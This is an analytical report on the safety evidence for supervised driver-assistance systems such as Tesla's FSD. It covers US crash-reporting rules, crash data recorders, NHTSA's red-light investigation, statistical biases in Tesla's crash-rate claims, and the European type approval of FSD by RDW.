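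Enthusiasts who volunteer for new software may watch it more closely than other owners, or may trust it more, so their results are a poor guide to how a typical owner will manage. A manufacturer could instead run a proper experiment, at almost no extra cost, by installing the new version on cars chosen at random from everyone who uses the system and comparing them with cars still on the old version over the same weeks.

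### How evidence ages

Once a new version replaces the driving network, miles driven on the old one no longer measure how the current software performs. They can still count as evidence, but only with an argument that the two versions are similar in the ways that matter.

Statisticians sometimes handle this by giving older data a weight *w* between 0 (worthless) and 1 (as good as new). If neither version has had a certain kind of crash, the rule of three becomes:

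**highest plausible crash rate ≈ 3 ÷ (new miles + *w* × old miles)**

Suppose the old version covered 100 million miles without such a crash and the new one has covered 2 million.

| Weight given to old miles | Evidence supports at most one crash per |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 million miles |
| 0.5 | 17 million miles |
| 0.1 | 4 million miles |
| 0 | 0.7 million miles |

The conclusion changes by a factor of 50 depending on *w*, and counting miles can't determine *w*. Engineers have to justify the value they choose by explaining what changed. The cameras and brakes are the same, so evidence about them carries over almost entirely. After an update to the maps, most of the old driving record probably still applies. After engineers retrain the whole network, the old network's record in fog or at roadworks may be a poor guide to how the new one performs there. Replaying recordings of earlier failures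 is worth doing to check that the new version avoids them, but it can't reveal new kinds of failure.

Drivers also keep their habits after an update, so an owner who has learned to watch the car at one junction may then be watching in the wrong place.

Evidence from older software becomes outdated, whether it is favorable or unfavorable. A manufacturer can reasonably point out that a crash two years ago involved software that has since been replaced, but it can't then count all the miles driven since the first version as the current version's record.

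### The American crash-reporting order

The Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. For Level 2, according to the NTSB, a crash counts if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of the following applies:

- somebody died;
- somebody went to hospital;
- the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist;
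- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

The 30-second window is sensible because a system may switch off, or the driver may grab the wheel, just before impact. But it also means that the system may not have caused a reported crash, or even been on when it happened. For example, a crash can qualify if another driver rear-ends the car at a red light.

Before 16 June 2025, manufacturers had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user, and five days to report the rest. The NTSB says NHTSA's amendment gave manufacturers five days for all these crashes. This seems a minor loss, since few investigations depend on getting a report four days sooner.

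A greater weakness is that the reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the crash. A manufacturer that never learns of a crash doesn't have to report it, and the order doesn't require it to equip its cars to alert it to crashes.

### Why one company files most of the reports

The NTSB counted the Level 2 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2025, leaving out those from companies testing automated driving:

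| Manufacturers | Reports each |
|---|---|
| Nine | Fewer than 10 |
| Eight | 10 to 31 |
| One | 60 |
| One | 99 |
| Tesla | 2,439 |

Tesla filed about 85% of all the crash reports, but it is also far better than other manufacturers at finding out about crashes, so its share doesn't show that its cars crash far more often. Telematics was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports and about 74% of reports from all manufacturers combined. Tesla filed 95% of the telematics reports.

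These percentages allow a rough test. Leaving out every report that came from telematics removes about 2,000 of Tesla's and about 100 of everyone else's. Tesla's share of the remainder is about 56%. That probably understates its share, because some of the crashes detected by telematics would have come to light anyway, through a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. So telematics explains a large part of the disparity but not all of it. Tesla's customers may use their systems more, or on harder roads, or the systems may be more dangerous. The counts can't distinguish these explanations, because the order doesn't collect miles driven. (Crash rates per mile are a separate question with problems of their own.)

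The low counts are also suspicious. In a study of nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, 54% of 2023 models had lane centring, and cars with lane centring generally have adaptive cruise control too. Some of the nine companies with fewer than ten reports may sell few such cars, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

A manufacturer can be slow to learn of crashes involving its own cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, when staff monitoring an online forum found a post about it. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when the NTSB asked about it. In both cases Ford then informed NHTSA, as the order requires.

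Ford learns of at least 92% of the incidents it looks into through its insurance service program. Most of these incidents turn out not to involve BlueCruise. Ford filed 35 reports in the period and listed telematics as the source for only two. One of the two concerned a system under development, and in the other, the driver reported the crash, according to the description.

In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's emergency-call feature contacted 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but Ford had not designed those data to include whether BlueCruise was active. The feature uses the driver's phone and has to be switched on beforehand. In San Antonio it made no call, probably because nobody had switched it on. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to automatically notify their manufacturer of any crash it must report. Ford's cars already transmit some crash data,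 so adding BlueCruise's status seems a modest demand.

Even Tesla, the company with the best data, has had trouble complying with the order. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla was filing its reports on time (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla's total may therefore also be incomplete or late, though presumably much less so than the totals of companies that rely on phone calls from customers.

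### What crash recorders leave out

After a crash, investigators use the event data recorder, which stores basic measurements such as speed and braking from the last few seconds. American cars don't have to have one, but the NTSB cites an estimate that 99.5% of 2021 models do. Federal rules specify what a recorder must store, but they don't require it to record whether a Level 2 system was on.

In late 2024 NHTSA extended the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised its frequency from 2 to 10 measurements per second. At 74.7 mph, the recording would cover the last 668 metres before a crash instead of the last 167. A recorder that met this standard would have covered the period around the second alert in San Antonio, but it wouldn't have been required to record the alert or whether BlueCruise was on.

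Investigators learned what they know about BlueCruise in the two fatal crashes from data that Ford recorded voluntarily. The main BlueCruise module saved no data from the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB never found the reason. Ford's continuous telematics recording of BlueCruise covered part of that trip but ended five and a half minutes before impact. It recorded nothing for the Philadelphia crash, where the module saved only the last two seconds of data and some very low-resolution images.

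Investigators needed Ford's help to retrieve this information, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The NTSB says that without this help, nobody could have established that the cars were in BlueCruise mode. Local police investigating an ordinary crash are unlikely to seek such help, so some crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably never recorded as such.

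The European Union has required cars to record more data since July 2022 for new models and since July 2024 for all new cars. According to the NTSB, recorders in these cars must store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in practice covers Level 2 functions. The US government had planned to consider adding similar data but dropped the plan in 2025. In its 2026 report, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require cars to record whether the driver-assistance system was available and active, what alerts it gave and which faults occurred. The NTSB had made similar recommendations in 2017 and eventually closed them, judging that they had been handled unacceptably.

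### The dispute over redacted reports

NHTSA publishes most of the reported information, but manufacturers can ask it to withhold confidential business information. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched one redacted report to a crash on 22 August 2026 in Vineland, New Jersey. A Tesla had crossed the grass median of a highway and hit an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. In the redacted report, Tesla had marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

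The police account and Tesla's report can both be true. The system may have steered off the road, or the driver may have taken over within the last 30 seconds and lost control. The redacted report doesn't show which happened, or whether the car was running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases that raise the same question.

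A list of crashes by software version would show competitors where Tesla's system is weak and how fast it is improving, which is a commercial argument for secrecy. But competitors can buy a Tesla and test it, whereas researchers and bereaved families have no substitute for the report. Without the system's name and version, outsiders also cannot count each version's crashes separately, which they need to do because evidence becomes outdated as the software changes. NHTSA can demand the full information, so redaction limits public scrutiny more than the agency's own investigations.

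### From complaints to an investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, after reports that Teslas with Full Self-Driving on had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and no deaths.

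| Alleged behaviour | Owner complaints | Crash reports under the order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or trying to enter oncoming lanes | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

(Some complaints describe more than one kind, so the rows can overlap.)

The two main sources complement each other. Reports under the order supplied 11 of the 14 crashes. Owners supplied 44 complaints, 41 of which involved no crash, and the regulator would not otherwise have learned of these near misses. In one complaint, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11656974* (2025), a woman returning to Boston from Washington with her family wrote that the system had behaved erratically and nearly caused a fatal accident. Such accounts are one-sided and come only from people who choose to write,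 so the 44 complaints show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the error might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but a fix at one intersection may not help at others with a similar layout. NHTSA later asked Tesla which map data each car was using and how the software resolves conflicts between the map and the cameras. The answers would help show whether the cause was specific to that intersection.

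In at least some of the red-light cases, the car came to a complete stop and then drove into the intersection, which a driver has little reason to expect. If a car pulls away at 2 m/s² and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car will be about 6 metres past the line when braking begins. Hard braking will stop it after another 2 metres, possibly in the path of crossing traffic. NHTSA is therefore asking both whether the software breaks traffic laws and whether an attentive driver would have had enough warning and time to prevent it. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports Tesla's general position that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

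By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent its information request, the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and 4 media reports. The agency also added railroad crossings to the investigation. Its eleven requests cover most of the gaps described above. Tesla must provide the software version for each incident, the miles driven each month with the system on and off, and every change that might affect the problem. If Tesla doesn't intend to recall the cars for such a change, it must explain why.

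Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time, saying that a keyword search had produced thousands of irrelevant records. It still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). After that, it expected to process ten incidents a week for the detailed answers. If the 80 items in NHTSA's file were all separate incidents, those alone would take eight weeks. Tesla also complained that it was answering two other large requests.

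The workload is plausible, but it also shows that what manufacturers find depends on what they have built their systems to look for. The company can detect an airbag deployment remotely, yet it apparently had no quick way to list reports of its cars running red lights.

NHTSA moved the deadline for most questions to 23 February and then granted further partial extensions. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla met the agency twice in early February and that the published meeting notes are entirely redacted. The latest agency document in the public file appears to be another extension, granted on 20 March 2026.

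The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, on 2 September, and there had been no recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). On 19 October, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed it among Tesla's regulatory concerns. No upgrade, closure or recall had become public by early December. (The poor-visibility investigation, EA26002, is a separate case.)

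Tesla has begun to release version 15. If NHTSA finds a defect in the versions its file describes, Tesla can reply that many cars no longer run them. The agency would then need evidence that the defect remains after the update, and the most direct source is Tesla's own data.

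## Do supervised systems reduce crashes?

The evidence so far doesn't convincingly show that supervised systems reduce crashes. Crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking clearly prevent crashes, but independent researchers have found no reliable extra benefit from partial automation. Tesla reports that its cars have a third as many serious collisions per mile with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on as when driven manually. Some of that gap comes from where people use the system, and nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of the rest is due to FSD itself.

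### The comparison one would want

Ideally, researchers would randomly choose the days on which the system is available, keeping the drivers, cars and roads the same. Any difference in crashes beyond chance would then be due to the system, including its effect on drivers' attention.

Some of the studies below compare cars that have the system with similar cars that don't, but lack data on whether drivers had switched it on. Others compare miles driven with the system on and off, although drivers chose when to use it.

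### Nissans and BMWs

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, took the first approach for the IIHS. She used police reports from 2013 to 2022 in 17 states on Nissan Rogues of model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis of model years 2013 to 2017. She got each car's features from the manufacturers and its mileage from odometer readings. She adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

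She counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, in which the car hit a vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. Her main analysis covered limited-access highways, where drivers use the systems most. As a check, she repeated it for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have the systems on.

Rogues with emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes on highways as Rogues without it. The table shows how crash rates differed when cars had partial automation on top of the relevant crash-avoidance features:

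| Crash type | Limited-access highways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue hits vehicle ahead | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Rogue leaves its lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW leaves its lane | 11% lower, not significant | No significant difference |

Rogues with partial automation crashed less on highways, but they also crashed less where the system was probably off (last column), so something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, because the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark and IIHS (2024) found from Nissan's marketing materials that Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights.

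Cicchino concludes that partial automation is a convenience feature until there is strong evidence otherwise. That is a reasonable default, but her study could easily have missed a real benefit. She cites research on General Motors' Super Cruise in which drivers never used the system in 28% of equipped cars, and in the rest it was on for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available. If a system is on for a fifth of highway miles and halves crashes during those miles, the overall crash rate falls by only 10%. A fall that small would be hard to detect, because the 95% confidence interval for the BMWs runs from 32% fewer lane departures to 17% more.

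Both systems were also early designs that required hands on the wheel, and the newest cars in the study were from model year 2019.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, had already studied insurance claims for the same models. Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and partial automation brought no further reduction. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with emergency braking and 25% with adaptive cruise control as well, but partial automation added nothing significant. The benefit of cruise control is itself doubtful, because Cicchino found that BMWs with it also had better emergency braking. The claims data don't include the type of road, so claims from parking lots could hide a benefit on highways.

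Research on newer cars mostly confirms that crash-avoidance features help. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* describes a claims study of 2015–23 Mazdas. Property-damage claims were 13% lower with the most basic package and 39% lower with the most comprehensive one, according to Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026). The most comprehensive package included adaptive cruise control, but emergency braking that also detects pedestrians and automatic braking in reverse added the most benefit. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports injury-crash reductions in 2020–24 GM cars ranging from 14% with lane-keeping assistance to 57% with emergency braking.

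Crash-avoidance features leave fewer crashes for partial automation to prevent. Rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021, according to Cicchino, and these features already prevent some of them.

The evidence on Super Cruise is mixed. Cicchino cites a 2022 study that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between GM cars with and without the system. She also cites a 2023 study in which hard braking was less common with the system on than in manual driving under similar conditions. GM claims 700 million hands-free miles without an at-fault crash, but at-fault crashes are only some of all crashes, as Koopman (2025) notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

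### Nine times safer, or three

Tesla has far more data than any of these studies and knows when the system was on. Its October 2026 safety report, which Tesla Mag describes, covers the previous twelve months in North America. Cars with FSD on drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, which Tesla defines as collisions that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

| Car and driver | Miles per major collision | FSD's lead |
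|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on, driver supervising | 6,006,200 | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |
| Tesla from before 2014, without those features | 845,915 | 7.1 times |
| Estimated US average | 660,164 | 9.1 times |

Tesla's claim that FSD is nine times safer comes from the last row, which compares Teslas, averaging 4.1 years old, with American vehicles overall, averaging 12.8 years old (Reuters, 2026). The second row is a much fairer comparison because both groups are Teslas with emergency braking. In that row, FSD's advantage is about threefold.

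Tesla also counts crashes differently for its own cars and for the US average. It counts its own collisions when an airbag deploys, but estimates the national rate from crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. At Reuters' request, Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute compared airbag crashes in both groups, which cut the tenfold advantage Tesla had earlier claimed to about threefold.

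If the same correction applies to the October figures, the average American vehicle goes roughly two million miles between airbag crashes, about as far as a manually driven Tesla. That is surprisingly poor for such a new fleet. (One bias runs the other way, since Tesla's sensors also register collisions that nobody reports to the police.)

Tesla's claim of seven times fewer minor collisions is even weaker. Tesla has no matching national count of minor collisions, so it estimates one from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars.

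Chance explains almost none of the threefold lead. A count of 1,579 typically varies at random by about its square root, which is 40, or 2.5%. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 5% either way, which gives a range of roughly 2.8 to 3.1 for the lead. More miles would narrow that range but wouldn't correct a bias.

### Where and when people switch it on

Road type is the easiest bias to correct. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, breaks down North American collisions between January and October 2025 for FSD on cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer:

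| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Overall, the manual collision rate was 2.5 times the FSD rate, but FSD does more of its driving on highways, which have the fewest collisions per mile. At the manual collision rate for each type of road, the miles driven with FSD would have produced about 752 major collisions instead of 382, which reduces the ratio to 2.0. A similar correction would lower October's ratio from three to about 2.3.

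Weather probably skews the comparison in FSD's favour too. Tesla acknowledges in the same evidence that it can't control for weather, lighting, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. Manually driven Teslas had an average of eight major highway collisions a day in 2025, but the variance of the daily counts was nearly four times what chance would produce. Something made certain days much worse than others, and winter storms are a likely cause. If people drive manually on those days, the extra collisions add to the count for manual driving and not to FSD's.

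Drivers' choices about when to use the system can create a large gap in crash rates even if the system does nothing for safety. Suppose that 90 of every 100 miles are easy and 10 are hard, and that crashes are ten times as frequent on hard miles. Drivers use the system for half of the easy miles and none of the hard ones, which leaves 45 easy and 10 hard miles driven manually. If the crash rate on easy miles is 1, the rate on manual miles is (45 + 100) ÷ 55, or about 2.6 times the rate with the system on.

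Nobody knows how closely this resembles real use. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman cites reports that FSD may also switch off in sun glare, which makes driving harder for people too.

People who use FSD may differ from other drivers. Very young drivers crash more often than middle-aged ones, and Koopman suspects that people who pay for FSD are more mature and live in places with better roads. These differences would make FSD look safer, but the size of the effect is unknown because Tesla doesn't adjust for age, whereas Cicchino did. Comparing crash rates in each FSD user's assisted and manual miles would remove much of this bias.

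Car age could affect the comparison even among Teslas. In the European evidence, Tesla limits the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4 but describes no such limit for manually driven cars with active safety features, so some of the manually driven cars may have older emergency braking.

### What counts as an FSD collision

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over from FSD six seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, even if FSD created the situation. Koopman and Reuters both contrast this five-second window with the 30-second window in the federal reporting order.

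The rule favours FSD, but probably not by much. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* puts the manual mileage with active safety features at about 35 billion in an earlier edition of the report. At that mileage, about 2,400 collisions counted as manual would have to be counted as FSD collisions to eliminate FSD's lead. That is more than the total Tesla currently attributes to FSD, and it seems unlikely that so many happened between 5 and 30 seconds after a takeover.

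The airbag threshold has a less predictable effect. Tesla also counts minor collisions, but only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 48 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h. If no airbag or other restraint deploys, the collision may appear in neither count, even if the pedestrian dies. This omission affects manual driving too, so it biases the comparison only if pedestrian collisions make up a different share of crashes under FSD than under manual driving. The published rates don't show whether they do.

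Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla reported receiving no data. The missing data makes Tesla look better against the national average, but it should matter less when comparing one group of Teslas with another.

### Tesla's case and its critics

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, because the same sensors record both groups. Tesla also counts every collision regardless of fault, which Koopman considers good practice. Tesla says it and RDW spent several months checking the records behind the 2025 figures, including whether each collision was attributed to the right kind of driving. These checks make simple counting errors less likely, but they can't correct for the conditions in which people chose to use the system.

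Tesla's best argument may be that FSD's rate of major collisions on urban collector roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features barely changed. A constant difference in caution between FSD users and other owners can't explain that drop. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold over the same period, so the 2025 figures include many new users who may drive differently from earlier ones. On highways, the FSD rate rose by 17%, which could be due to chance.

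Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted considered Tesla's report misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation. Koopman thinks the report supports no useful conclusion, and a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims. They also asked the agency to require manufacturers to disclose mileage, road types and the data behind their safety statistics.

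Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" on its public website, but in the evidence for European regulators it describes the results as observational associations and warns against reading them as causal estimates from an experiment.

Tesla's crash-rate advantage after correcting for road type should be described cautiously, because a difference almost as large can be misleading. Cicchino's study of Nissan Rogues found that on slow roads, cars without partial automation had 1.75 times the rear-end crash rate of cars with it, even after she adjusted for several differences. The system was probably seldom on at those speeds, so it probably explains little of the gap.

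Still, Koopman's verdict seems too sweeping. If FSD doubled the rate of major collisions, the remaining biases would have to favour it by a factor of more than four to produce a 2.3-fold lead, which is possible but not very plausible. The figures are therefore some evidence against a large increase in airbag crashes in the conditions where people use FSD, and much weaker evidence of a benefit.

### Twenty-five times better at what?

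Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in FSD's "critical intervention rate" with version 15. Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, went further on X, calling the new version 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet.

Tesla hasn't defined "critical intervention". The term could cover any urgent takeover, or only one that prevented a collision according to a simulation, and changing the definition could alter the result considerably. Tesla also hasn't published the starting rate, the number of interventions, the miles driven, or the roads and drivers involved. Without these, readers can't tell whether the two versions were used in comparable conditions.

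A 25-fold reduction in interventions would not mean 25 times fewer collisions, because Tesla's collision figures include those that other drivers cause. If one in ten of all collisions is unavoidable for FSD and its driver, even perfect software and supervision could reduce the total at most tenfold.

The collision claim would also take more driving to verify than version 15 could have had at launch. The claimed rate is one major collision per 150 million miles (25 times 6 million). By the rule of three, supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 450 million miles without a major collision. All the cars using FSD together cover that distance in about 17 days at last year's average, but only a first group of customers had version 15 at launch.

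Reuters reports that screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, and one former worker said the figure rose and fell with no consistent improvement. This concerns earlier versions, so it doesn't contradict the new claim, but it suggests that a single favourable comparison of intervention rates could be misleading.

### The driver's share of the result

All of these crash rates for supervised systems measure the car and driver together. Suppose, for simplicity, that every major collision with FSD on comes from a system error that the driver failed to correct. The same record of one collision per 6 million miles could then describe very different software:

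| Share of dangerous errors the driver corrects | Miles per major collision without the driver |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000,000 |
| 90% | 600,000 |
| 99% | 60,000 |

In the first case, the car alone would crash less often than a person driving a Tesla manually, and in the last it would crash about 34 times as often. Tesla's collision figures aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth, so "safer than a human" is a misleading description of what they measure.

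Tesla's robotaxis, which had human safety monitors, crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles in Austin, Texas (Fortune, 2026). One estimate for an average driver over that distance is 1.6 crashes, and another is about four. These counts may not be comparable with the robotaxi count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that only 22% of the crashes reported for highly automated vehicles were definitely or possibly serious enough for someone to report to the police. At that share, about three of the 14 crashes would be that serious, too few for a useful comparison with 1.6.

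Teoh and colleagues studied Waymo's driverless taxis, which have no supervising driver, and found that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers limit that result to the driverless vehicles they studied, so it can't supply the missing evidence about FSD.

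## What do the rules in the United States, Europe and China require?

In Europe, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a Level 2 system, and approval depends partly on how the car monitors its driver. The United States has no federal standard for how well such a system must drive or how closely it must monitor the driver, so a manufacturer can sell one without approval. China approves cars before sale and has drafted a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems.

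### Permission first, or investigation afterwards

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has been through both the American and the European process. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Since no federal standard covers Level 2 driving, Tesla did not have to certify the system before giving selected customers a test version in October 2020.

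NHTSA can still act if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars for a software update because the existing software could, among other things, go straight from a turn-only lane or roll through a stop sign. NHTSA's 2025 investigation of traffic violations again includes reports of cars going straight from turn lanes, so the recall apparently didn't eliminate the problem.

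In Europe, a vehicle authority must approve a driver-assistance system before customers can use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, examined Tesla's system for more than 18 months before any Dutch customer could use it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, a European authority also tests every update before it ships and can refuse it.

### What UN Regulation 171 demands

The main European rulebook for Level 2 systems is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations body that maintains international vehicle rules. It took effect on 22 September 2024. The regulation's term for these systems is "driver control assistance systems".

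| Subject | What the regulation asks for |
|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | The car checks the driver's hands and where the driver is looking |
| Warnings | The car asks for hands or eyes to return, becomes more insistent, and finally brings itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond |
| System limits | The manufacturer defines them, and the car detects as far as it can when it reaches one |
| Information | The manufacturer explains the limits to drivers and doesn't describe the system misleadingly |
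| Safety management | The authority audits how the manufacturer finds and controls risks in design and use |
| After sale | The manufacturer monitors the system and reports to the authority |

The authority combines this audit with tests on a track and on public roads. The regulation doesn't set a maximum crash rate, which would be hard to verify before sale.

The original version assumed that drivers kept their hands on the wheel and started or confirmed each manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Amendments have loosened both conditions. A revised version took effect on 26 September 2025, and by June 2026 authorities could approve a hands-off system for motorways, according to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency.

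A further revision, the 02 series, extends hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, such as lane changes that the car itself decides to make. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent the draft to a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that Norway's representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but worried that the extensions would bring these systems too close to automated driving. The concern is reasonable because each extension leaves the driver with less to do.

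### Approval by exemption

Even the revised regulation didn't cover everything Tesla wanted to sell. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, which allows new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

According to Traficom, the main conflicts with current law are that Tesla's system allows hands-off driving outside motorways and can adapt its speed to other traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. Some exemptions were needed only because current law is written for separate functions, while Tesla's end-to-end software works as a single unit.

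RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 and later described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff made more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. They also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. RDW says it checked that Tesla's data were complete and accurate and independently reviewed the statistics.

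That is a serious examination, but 1.8 million kilometres are too few to show much about severe crashes. Tesla reports one major collision per 2.03 million miles, or about 3.3 million kilometres, for its manually driven cars in North America. A system that crashed at the same rate would have a 58% chance of covering 1.8 million kilometres without a major collision. If most of the test drivers were Tesla's own trained staff, the comparison also favours the system.

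RDW said in April that strict driver monitoring made Tesla's system safer than other driver-assistance systems. In its June explanation, RDW used thephrase "at least as safe", a weaker claim that is closer to what Article 39 requires.

By then nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, although RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. The cars had also averaged only about 600 kilometres each, so many owners were probably still new to the system, and several of the road studies found that drivers became less attentive over the first weeks. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. In late November RDW said it had not had to intervene over relevant incidents since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

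### Speeding, slippery roads and sealed files

Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for an EU decision. Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to do so. One of the main reasons others hesitated was the speed offset, a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%.

With the full offset, the car could drive at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, which would make its braking distance 2.25 times as long. Tesla argued that a car driving strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster, and that the system sometimes misreads the limit. TechCentral.ie reports that Sweden's transport administration opposed EU approval unless Tesla removed the car's ability to speed.

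Tesla compromised with Germany on a maximum offset of 10% above the speed limit. RDW approved the change in early November, and the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. The maximum in a 30 km/h zone is 33 km/h, which lengthens the braking distance by 21% compared with driving at the limit. The new maximum is a large improvement but doesn't meet Sweden's demand.

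Traficom's concerns were more about the driver. It calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". It asked whether a Finnish driver could intervene at speed on a slippery road. A driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to take hold of it, possibly while the system is turning it, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Traficom also examined overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. Drivers in BMW's Phoenix trial got their hands back on the wheel quickly, but they were on an Arizona highway, not in the conditions Traficom was concerned about.

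Finland nevertheless recognised the approval in November, expecting further measures to keep drivers attentive, and some followed within days. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* (2026) reports that inattentive drivers will now get earlier warnings. A driver caught not paying attention during a manoeuvre gets a full "strike", which counts toward losing use of the system. Drivers must also use a scroll wheel to confirm any speed cap higher than the one the system has chosen.

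The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, objects to the approval itself. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) says the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires. The American research on partial automation supports ETSC on this point, although Article 39 requires only equivalent safety.

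Outsiders can't check whether Tesla met that standard. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it and that the law limits what it can publish. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. RDW could presumably publish collision counts and its definition of a relevant incident without revealing how the software works.

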